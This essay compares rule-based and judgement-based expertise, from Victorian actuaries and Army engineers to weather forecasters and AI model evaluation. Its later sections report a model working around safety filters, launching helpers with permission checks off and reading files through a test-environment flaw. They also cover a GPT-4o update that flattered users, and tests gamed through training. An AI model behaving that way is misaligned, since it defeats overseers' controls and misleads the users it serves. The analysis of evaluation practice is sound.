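Leading actuaries, whose profession gave actuarial rules their name, once told Parliament that their work could not be done by rule. Part of that work was judging whether a life insurer could pay its future claims. *History of Actuarial Profession* (2004), in the Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science, explains that an insurer's cash on hand is not enough to settle this, because many of the claims, and many of the premiums that will help pay them, are years away.

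Whether an insurer is sound depends heavily on assumptions. Suppose it must pay £100 in 20 years and has set aside £50. If its investments earn 4 per cent a year, it needs only about £46 today, so £50 is enough. If they earn 3 per cent, it needs about £55, and £50 is too little. If a law required every insurer to assume 4 per cent, they would all pass, and if that figure proved too high, they would all run short together.

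British life insurance was in turmoil in the 1840s. Promoters provisionally registered 47 companies in 1845 alone, and none of them still existed in 1887. Charles Dickens put a fraudulent life insurance company into *Martin Chuzzlewit*. In 1853 a parliamentary committee took evidence on how the government could tell a sound company from an unsound one.

Experienced actuaries from reputable companies answered that no official procedure could do it. They warned that uniform rules might produce "uniform errors", according to Porter's account as quoted in Surfing Complexity's blog post *Book review* (2024). When the committee asked Samuel Ingall about the accuracy of companies' financial reports, he replied that the best security was "the character of the parties giving them". Another witness, William Farr, assured the members that "actuaries are gentlemen". A decade earlier, Charles Ansell had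 told a different committee he feared that the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant young mathematician "without any experience whatever".

The actuaries largely got their way. Their professional body, the Institute of Actuaries, was only five years old. When its journal reprinted *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations*, the editors noted with satisfaction how closely the recommendations matched the Institute's own resolutions. In *‘Freedom with Publicity’*, Booth (2011) describes Britain's legal framework from 1870 as generally liberal and says that actuaries particularly supported it.

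Their argument about assumptions was good, but they also had an interest in the outcome. The Spectator's *The Third Period of Assurance*, published in September 1853, describes a long quarrel in which older insurers called newer companies' methods "dangerous". A public standard would have let a new company show it was as sound as an old one. Booth thinks even the liberal framework probably made it harder for new companies to enter the market.

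Nobody could check the actuaries' judgement against results, either. The Spectator took comfort that no insurer had yet failed to pay a lawful policy. But a policy sold to a healthy man of 30 in 1845 might not fall due until the 1880s, so that record was weak evidence that the newer companies were sound.

### The army engineers and the cost-benefit ratio

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds dams, levees and shipping channels. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Porter's study of the agency. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and seldom checked its calculations closely.

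In 1927 Congress told the Corps to study the country's major river basins, and the engineers began to estimate some of the benefits and costs. According to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), the Flood Control Act of 1936 then made comparing the two a legal requirement. Congress could not authorise a flood-control project unless the Corps found that its benefits exceeded its costs.

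Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, attributes the Corps's standard methods to its opponents, not to the law alone. Electricity companies saw public dams as unfair competition and argued that the engineers had exaggerated the value of the dams' power by ignoring how demand varies through the day. Railway companies objected to canals. At congressional hearings, their representatives made the Corps explain how it had sampled shippers, forecast freight and chosen its interest rates. They stopped few projects but made it hard for the engineers to defend a figure by appealing to their own expertise.

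Other government agencies caused the Corps more trouble. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the western states, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice between them depend on whether the dam would do more for irrigation or flood control. The agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade.

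Officials concluded that they needed one method for everyone. The Bureau of the Budget supervised the writing of it, and the agencies recruited economists to help apply it. *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (Porter, 2007) traces the use of cost-benefit analysis in government to engineers rather than economists, who became involved later. The liver formula in medicine settled a similar dispute between hospitals.

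### How defensive numbers bend

An agency that adopts a number to defend its decisions has a reason to make that number favourable. One way is through the choice of discount rate, the interest rate used to convert future benefits into present value. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and brings benefits of $5 million a year for 50 years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are worth about $129 million today, and the ratio of benefits to costs is 1.29. At 5 per cent, they are worth about $91 million, and the ratio is 0.91. The same dam therefore passes the legal test only at the lower rate.

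The 1936 test is therefore mechanical only in its last step. People choose the discount rate, the life of the dam and the list of benefits, and then the rule compares two totals. The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* describes such assumptions as central to deciding which projects go ahead. In a Corps oral history, a veteran of these projects doubted that the analysis had become more accurate as it grew more elaborate: "The sophistication makes it appear like we are getting better answers."

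Outside checks have helped only partly. GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers* (2019), a congressional audit of eight Corps flood studies, found that the Corps followed many good practices but considered the limits of the computer model behind its flood damage estimate in only one study. Cost-benefit analysis does not always settle disputes. A Cato Institute article argues that it has added to the deadlock over flood control in the Chehalis Basin in Washington state.

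Bending rules can also make them longer. Porter's example is income tax, where accountants look for loopholes, the authorities write new regulations to close them, and the accountants look for loopholes in those. He still thinks almost nobody would prefer having an expert tell each citizen what to pay. The expert might be fairer than the code, but people would soon suspect favouritism. A rule that people can bend may still be better than unchecked discretion, because opponents can see its assumptions and attack them, as the railways did.

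### Porter's thesis and its critics

Porter claims that the demand for impersonal rules is a response to distrust. Private judgement works best in close-knit groups, and a profession that the public trusts can keep using it. When powerful outsiders can challenge a profession's decisions, its members adopt explicit rules to protect themselves, because someone who follows a published procedure is harder to accuse of bias. On this view, heavy use of numbers can be a sign of political weakness, though many people would take it as a sign of scientific maturity.

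American accountants are his best contrast with the British actuaries. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading accountants also argued that figures mislead without expert interpretation and that the public should rely on professional judgement. They largely lost, and the profession set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, from dictating everything. Since the two professions made much the same argument, its quality probably doesn't explain why they got opposite results.

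The thesis also helps explain why many psychologists accepted strict statistical rules for their research while rejecting formulas for their patients. One edition of the American Psychological Association's publication manual told researchers to treat a significance test "like an income tax return". Porter traces the use of such tests to fields that had to convince doubtful outsiders, including parapsychology and educational testing. Clinicians seeing patients in private had no comparable audience. In medicine, too, drug regulators demanded statistical trials while doctors kept their discretion over diagnosis.

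The thesis can become circular. Porter suggests defining an elite as people entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest. If a secure profession is one that keeps its discretion, then secure professions keep their discretion by definition. To test the idea, a historian would need a separate measure of security, such as who can cut the profession's budget or overrule its decisions in court. Porter also chose his cases knowing how they ended, and nobody knows how many exposed professions never adopted rules.

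Low status alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a profession adopt rules. Clinical psychologists in the 1950s had less authority than psychiatrists, yet most of them rejected formulas. Their critics were mainly other psychologists, who could embarrass them in print but not take decisions away from them. Forensic examiners face opposing lawyers, and they use structured tools much more often. These cases fit the thesis better if the pressure to adopt rules comes from challengers with real power rather than from a profession's low standing.

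Surfing Complexity reads Porter as saying that rigorous methods spread because of distrust, not because they gave better results. Porter is more careful in his 1996 article, where he grants that psychologists and sociologists also had good scientific reasons to use statistics. His thesis leaves open how well the rules work, since the motive for adopting a rule is not evidence of its accuracy. Burgess's parole tally would have been just as accurate if the parole board had adopted it only to silence its critics.

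Some fields don't use numbers as a shield. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of environmental risk assessment, where everyone in the public debate knows that values and assumptions influence the calculations. The field flourishes anyway, and the reviewer thinks admitting this influence has made it stronger. Looking impersonal may therefore be only one way for experts to win trust with numbers.

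The actuaries' later history complicates the thesis further, because the profession gained more rules and more official discretion in the same period. As their numbers grew, it became harder to rely on each actuary's good character, and the profession in Britain, the United States and several other countries adopted written standards. That fits Porter well. But insurance also became too complex for regulators to cover every public concern in detailed rules, so some governments gave actuaries more responsibility. In 1977, for example, Canada began requiring life insurers to appoint a valuation actuary.

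### Statistical guidance reaches the forecasters

Weather forecasters could find out within a day or two whether a rule forecast better than they did. By the 1960s, computers were using the equations of physics to predict how the atmosphere would move. These models described broad conditions over large areas, so a forecaster still had to work out what they meant for the next day's temperature in a particular town.

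In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the US National Weather Service began to do this step by formula too, according to Dallavalle and Dagostaro (2004). The first method, called "perfect prog", used past observations to link the state of the atmosphere to local weather, then treated the computer's prediction of the atmosphere as if it were perfect. By 1973 the service had replaced it with Model Output Statistics (MOS), which links the computer's past predictions to the weather that followed.

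The newer method, MOS, can correct the model's systematic errors. If the model has usually been three degrees too warm at a valley airport on clear, calm nights, the MOS equation for that airport subtracts about three degrees on such nights. MOS is therefore an actuarial rule. Forecasters received its results as guidance and could change them before issuing the official forecast.

The service also scored its forecasters. Dagostaro describes a national programme that had run for about 30 years by the early 2000s and covered temperature, the chance of rain, snowfall, wind, cloud and visibility for one or more cities in each local office's area. It generally compared the forecaster's skill with that of the MOS guidance for the same weather. Clinical psychology had no routine comparison like this.

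The penalty for a probability forecast is usually the squared distance between forecast and outcome, a measure that Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950. Suppose the guidance gives a 30 per cent chance of rain and the forecaster raises it to 50. If it rains, the change lowers the penalty by 0.24, from 0.49 to 0.25, and if it stays dry, the change raises the penalty by 0.16, from 0.09 to 0.25. Making this change repeatedly therefore lowers the forecaster's total penalty only if it rains on more than 40 per cent of the days on which they make it. After a few dozen such days, they can begin to see whether their overrides are helping.

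### What human forecasters added

For a long time, weather forecasters improved on computer models. In the two decades to the early 2010s, forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center, which issues national forecasts for the United States, beat two American models by 20 to 40 per cent at predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall on the first day of the forecast. They beat the main European model by 5 to 15 per cent. They also predicted maximum temperatures several days ahead better than MOS guidance from the American global model.

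The forecasters' advantage disappeared against the best statistically corrected ensembles, which they could not beat at predicting rain or maximum temperature. An ensemble runs a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions to show the range of possible weather. Statisticians had corrected these ensembles for their usual errors and adjusted them to local detail.

Part of the forecasters' earlier advantage may have come from reading several models and choosing between them. A formula can do some of this by averaging the models. Baars, Mass and Albright note in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* that the average of MOS forecasts from two or more models did particularly well against people in forecasting contests. Goldberg had found a similar benefit from averaging the judgments of 29 psychologists.

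The forecasters' lead did not shrink steadily on every measure, and for maximum temperature their lead over the American MOS guidance grew over five years near the end of the period. One possible reason is that they could also consult newer guidance, so they were being compared with a rule that was no longer the best available. Huntemann later found that experimental guidance from the European model gave more decisive rain probabilities than either the American guidance or the official forecasts, and suggested that forecasters use it. Forecasters who do so will beat the older guidance partly because they are following a better rule.

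When forecasters moved a temperature at least 8°F (4.4°C) away from the MOS figure, they generally improved the forecast by a large amount. For extreme rainfall, they added the most value at short range. This supports Grove and Meehl's advice to override a rule only for strong reasons. But a large change can produce a large improvement only when the guidance is badly wrong, so the result does not show how well forecasters would do if told to make bigger changes.

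### Machine-learned forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Weather services have since begun to use models that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into operation in February 2025. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Weather Service's parent agency, launched three systems on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). The main one adapts Google DeepMind's GraphCast model using NOAA's data. TechSpot's *NOAA rolls out AI weather models* reports that the adapted model finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, with 0.3 per cent of the computing the physics-based system needs.

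The second system is an ensemble of 31 AI forecasts. Accounts differ on its accuracy. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* describes it as comparable to the physics-based ensemble while using 9 per cent of the computing resources, whereas Ocean News' *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that it stays skilful for 18 to 24 hours longer. The third system combines the two ensembles without a forecaster choosing between them, and it did consistently better than either in early tests.

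NOAA has kept the older models running alongside the new ones. Shi (2026), who works on forecast evaluation at the agency, warns that AI models make distinctive kinds of errors and do better on some aspects of the weather than others. For example, the main AI system forecast the tracks of tropical cyclones with much smaller errors at longer range, but NOAA was still working to improve its hurricane forecasts. A forecaster who has learned where the physics-based model tends to go wrong cannot assume the AI model will go wrong in the same places.

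The older figures on human skill also predate these systems, so they don't show how much a forecaster can add to an AI forecast. But in June 2026, the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026) announced that the agency had added all three systems to its standard evaluation programme.

### Distrust and feedback

A profession can come to rely on rules because outsiders distrust its judgement, or because it sees the rules perform well in a running comparison. Distrust can lead to rules even when nobody will know the results for decades, as with a dam or a life insurance policy. A running comparison requires frequent, similar forecasts, quick outcomes, and someone to score the rule and the expert on the same cases. Comparison is also easier in weather forecasting because a forecast of rain, unlike a nurse's warning of violence, does not change what happens.

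Distrust gives people a reason to satisfy a rule even when doing so doesn't improve their decisions. An AI developer that had to pass a regulator's test would face the same temptation as an engineer who needs a benefit-cost ratio above one. Scoring predictions against outcomes makes this kind of distortion harder to hide. If a forecaster always raises the chance of rain to avoid complaints, dry days will worsen their score.

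Forecasters can still do well on a score that leaves out something important. GraphCast's developers trained it to minimise the squared error at each point on the map, which favours smooth forecasts that tend to understate extremes. A forecast that puts a fierce storm slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, for predicting the storm where it did not happen and for missing it where it did, so a forecast that blurs the storm can score better. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) lists replacing this measure among the changes that took effect in July 2026.

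The weather case supports the idea that missing feedback helped to sustain clinicians' resistance, but forecasters also had scientific training and kept the last word on the official forecast. Better training or less threat to their professional self-image could also explain why they used guidance. Feedback alone was not enough for Goldberg's judges, so if it made the difference in weather forecasting, that was probably because forecasters' scores were set beside the guidance's for decades.

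The two pressures can also work together. An agency that builds dams could record the benefits it forecast for each project and compare them with the actual benefits 10 or 20 years later. The results would come too late to change the decisions about those dams, but opponents could see which assumptions had been too generous, and the agency would have better figures for the next dam.

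## How AI developers test models, and where informal judgement enters

AI developers keep scores too, mostly from tests they run on their own models before release. A system card, the document a developer publishes with a model, describes these tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Yet the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the next version's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), calls Anthropic's assessments of catastrophic risk "a function of vibes". Both can be true, because a developer can use scores at one step of a release and informal judgement at another.

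### The steps of a release

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, only to people and organisations it has vetted. A release like this involves roughly six steps, which overlap in practice:

| Step | What happens | Is it mechanical? |
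|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Software gives the model sets of problems and scores the answers | The scoring is, but people choose the tests |
| Expert testing | Specialists try dangerous tasks with the model or try to break its safeguards | Mostly not, though software is taking over part of it |
| Vibe checks | People use the model and report how its behaviour feels to them | No |
| Trials in use | Staff and partners work with the model while the developer watches for misbehaviour | Partly, where software flags the incidents |
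| Combined verdict | Staff decide what all the evidence says about each risk | No, though written thresholds guide them |
| Decision | The company decides whether to release the model and with which safeguards | No |

Anthropic itself ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1. It ran some of them on a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, so that refusals could not hide what the model was able to do.

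Expert testing also produces numbers, but these are people's impressions written down as scores, like many of the items in Wittman's scale for schizophrenia. Mowshowitz quotes results from a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in which one group worked on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that redoing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

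Software is taking over some of the work of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of automating the search for jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safeguards, with a method at least as effective as the hundreds of outsiders who earn rewards for reporting them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal in October, after comparing its system with the results of reward programmes that ran from April to September. The system's findings had to be more substantial "in aggregate", which leaves room for judgement about how much each jailbreak counts. Still, Anthropic's attempt to replace skilled attackers with an automated system suggests that it does not dislike mechanical methods on principle.

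Vibe checks leave less evidence in published documents. Anthropic's launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that the new models produce text up to 30 per cent faster, which anyone can check with a clock. It also reports that testers found them clearer communicators than their predecessors, a judgement that depends on the reader.

Trial use can reveal behaviour that nobody wrote a test for. While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5.1, monitoring showed the model working around safety filters and, very rarely, launching helper programs with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs monitored. An outside partner also saw the model use a flaw in its isolated test environment to read files elsewhere. Anthropic again relied on judgement when it rated that incident as low severity.

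### People who build on models, and people who use them

Much of the evidence that people evaluate AI by feel comes from outside the labs that train the leading models. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026). Most were building products on models that other companies had trained. One product transcribed conversations between doctors and patients, and a single error in the transcript could reverse a diagnosis.

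Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to models whose answers vary from one run to the next, whereas researchers had tended to see manual testing as a stopgap until better metrics arrived. Van der Maden and colleagues also found that teams often collected evaluation data but could not act on it, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the document search, or the model.

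That is a good reason to read a model's answers as well as count its errors. A score might show that 8 per cent of the transcripts contain a mistake without showing what to fix, but someone who reads the bad transcripts may notice that most of them involve drug names. Meehl never claimed that a formula could do this open-ended work. But the interviews don't show that vibe checks are an accurate way to decide whether a product is good enough. The students in Dana's experiments also found their interviews informative when the answers were random.

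Van der Maden and colleagues cite a larger study at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. They say it found that teams adding language models to software spent 76.6 per cent of their effort on manual testing, and that only 36.3 per cent had proper evaluation mechanisms. Manual testing can be mechanical rather than a vibe check, however, as when a tester works through a fixed list of questions and marks the answers against a written key.

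*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people who use the models, nearly all of them technical, who volunteered through social media. Of these, 82 per cent had tested a model informally with their own prompts, and 86 per cent had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its test scores suggested. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to volunteer. Their most common criterion was correctness, which 92 per cent selected, so these informal tests were not only about tone or style.

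The researchers also examined 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums and video reviews, then defined vibe-testing as people adapting both the questions they ask and the standards they use to judge the answers. They automated this with language models. One model turned a short description of a user, such as a novice Python student, into a profile and rewrote standard programming problems to suit that person. Another compared two answers from that user's point of view.

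Personalising the problems could reverse the result. Between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and its smaller model GPT-OSS-20B, the simulated beginner preferred GPT-5.1 on 3 per cent of the original problems and 77 per cent of the personalised ones. When the researchers reworded the problems without personalising them, the figure was 6 per cent, so rewording alone does not explain the change. For an advanced user, personalising the problems lowered GPT-5.1's share from 91 to 58 per cent.

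These results come from simulated users, so real beginners might not agree. But they show how two people could run sensible tests of the same models and reach opposite conclusions. They also show that much of a vibe check can become a fixed procedure once somebody writes down the questions and the standards. The researchers still used informal vibe-testing to choose the two models that helped label their data.

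None of these samples comes from a frontier safety team, which checks a leading developer's new models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Product teams and users mostly want to know whether a model suits their work. They can change course within days if it doesn't, while a safety team may need to rule out something nobody has seen happen. The studies support the claim that informal testing is common among people who build on or use models, but they are weak evidence about how the laboratories decide what is safe to release.

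### Choosing the tests

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, gives recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety evaluations. It defines a safety evaluation by the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The inputs include plainly harmful requests and innocent ones that carry a risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. The evaluation measures how likely the model is to contribute to harm and how bad the harm would be, rather than what the model is able to do.

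Test results help Anthropic decide whether a model is ready to release, which safeguards it needs and what to work on next. The company acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests "someone built". It also warns that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game. It responds by building better tests, which would be surprising if its developers preferred to trust their impressions.

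Someone still has to decide which inputs to try and what the right response would be. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) describes testing an Anthropic tool that helps developers write tests, using conversations from an assistant for people renting flats. He had to pick one of several possible failures suggested by the tool before he had read any of the conversations, so he could not tell whether the recommended one was a real problem. He advises reading real conversations before deciding what to measure. The skilled case readers in Meehl's 1954 book had a similar role.

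A small choice in a test's design can change what it seems to show. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it reported results on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. It used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, the organisation that made the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. The first version did not show this improvement, but OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which was published after OpenAI's report.

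Tests also lose value when a developer uses them to guide training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes this criticism of the system card for Claude 4, an earlier Anthropic model, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*. Anthropic ran the same tests on many versions of the model during training and used the results to train it to pass. Nostalgebraist infers that Anthropic continued until the model passed enough tests, then released that version. If so, the released model was bound to pass most of the tests, whether or not it behaved well in other situations.

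Suppose a flawed model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If a developer tests 20 independent flawed versions and keeps any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Versions from the same training run are not independent, so the true figure would differ. The problem is the same as judging a formula on the cases used to build it. A developer could reduce it by reserving some tests for the end and never training against them.

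### From scores to a verdict

Developers publish more about their test results than about how they combine them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard they had helped write for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

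At least one of the reports partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no report met that many for a single test. The best-described test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best-described test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

Some of the gaps made the scores hard to interpret. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers could not tell whether the test required careful planning or only recall of facts.

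No report specified what results would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each test. But if a model passes the threshold on three of six tests and there is no rule for combining the results, one reader could call the model dangerous and another safe, and both would be consistent with the published thresholds.

Reed and colleagues recommend that developers publish in advance an example of the evidence that would make them raise their estimate of the risk. They don't ask developers to bind themselves to a formula, and they accept that the science may be too young for that. Their comparison covers only three reports, one area of risk and question-based tests, and they think reporting has become more detailed over time.

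The Mythos 5.1 system card appeared more than a year later, and its main verdicts on weapons are still explicitly judgements. Anthropic uses capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which its policy calls for further safeguards or analysis. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The higher threshold is defined in words, so somebody has to decide which scores would meet it.

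Mowshowitz reviewed the next version and agreed that it fell short of that threshold, but he wanted to know what higher number would have crossed it. He thinks Anthropic's approach usually leads to good decisions, though he disputed the company's conclusion about another threshold, for automating AI research.

On a test of running online influence campaigns, the version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to be saturated, meaning that models now score too high for it to show that a dangerous ability is absent, and because the people the model had to influence were simulated. Anthropic in effect overrode the score. The point about simulated people is reasonable, but Anthropic knew it before running the test and could have decided then how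 much a high score would count.

Judgement can also make a verdict more cautious. In the same system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing the wrong aims) from "very low" to "low". An automated audit had found less misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5, though slightly more than in Opus 5. Anthropic raised the estimate because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about the risk.

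Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the fuller argument about misalignment in eight main claims. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive flaw that nobody has noticed. The report supports this with four claims that such a flaw is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on evidence such as experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trained the current ones. Together, these could justify "very unlikely" if they are independent, but they give much weaker support if one mistake could undermine them all. Readers can see each step of the reasoning, which the committee considering Jones for dental school would not have shown them, but Anthropic still relies on expert judgement to weigh the claims.

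Anthropic's early plans came closer to a mechanical rule. If a model passed one of the easier "yellow-line" tests, the company would have to pause training and deployment. It could resume after strengthening its safeguards, or after designing and running new tests that showed the model was below the real danger line. The second option still left the company some discretion.

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy leaves more to judgement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes its basic principle as flexibility supported by a "strong argument". He concludes that outsiders have to rely on trust, because Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time. Victorian actuaries asked Parliament for the same kind of trust.

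Outsiders are taking a larger part in testing models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

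An outside evaluator who reads everything and issues an overall opinion is also using expert judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that her field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions without trusting the evaluators' judgement.

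The leading AI companies test heavily and automate what they can, so the premise that developers prefer vibes to systematic evaluation is wrong about how these companies gather evidence. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it even relied on good metrics over its testers' unease. Judgement plays a part in choosing tests, but it dominates when companies combine the results and decide what to do. If a poorly chosen test misleads people, another organisation can run a better one, as SecureBio did, but outsiders cannot rerun the discussion in which a company's staff decided that a score in the danger range was inconclusive.

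## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: the metrics overruled the testers

OpenAI has described one such discussion in public, because the decision turned out badly. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Some of OpenAI's testers had been uneasy about the new version, but its test scores were good and the users who tried it liked it. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was flattering people absurdly. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday 28 April began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is OpenAI's main account of what happened.

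Anyone who knew only the studies of parole boards and clinics would have bet on the scores.

### How the model learned to flatter

Sycophancy in an AI model is a tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests. The updated GPT-4o complimented people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the plan had potential. About 500 million people were using the chatbot each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter account.

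OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them.

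Adding a signal reduces the influence of the others. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the older signals and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the older signals count for 80 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.66. If they count for only half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, and training will push the model towards flattery.

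OpenAI thinks something like this happened, though it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the company suspects the combination caused the trouble.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then compared these on live users in an A/B test, and a version that staff called HH won.

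| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Answers to fixed sets of questions, on subjects such as maths, coding and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm that a malicious user could cause, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Whether a small group of users liked the version and kept using it | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
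| Vibe checks | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the problem was well known. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made this research part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

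Before OpenAI launches a new model, experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well spend time using it and try to judge whether it is helpful and respectful in practice. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks" and acknowledges that they involve "an element of judgment and taste". It says the checks can catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss, so they were meant for cases like this one, where the testers disagreed with the numbers.

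Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too prone to prolonging conversations and validating the user with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

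Both accounts could be accurate if the testers discussed the problem among themselves but left the word out of their formal feedback. It matters which warning reached the people who made the decision, because a manager can do little with a report that a model feels off. If testers had reported that the model praised bad ideas, someone could have checked in an afternoon by giving HH and the existing version the same twenty bad business plans.

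OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of its testers' "subjective flags". The company launched it because users had responded well, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's own, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks.

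### A broken leg or the wrong outcome?

The testers' unease differs from a broken-leg case in two ways. A broken leg is a plain fact with obvious consequences, while the testers had only a vague impression. The A/B test would also have favoured any other version that flattered people in a way they enjoyed, so HH was not a rare exception to an otherwise sound measure.

The A/B test measured whether people liked the model and came back to it, but OpenAI also needed to know whether the model was good for them. The two usually go together, since people dislike wrong or useless answers, except that people may like flattery even when it is bad for them. As Recht argues, the choice of metric determines what kind of method will win, so a company that selects models by approval will tend to get the model that is best at winning approval.

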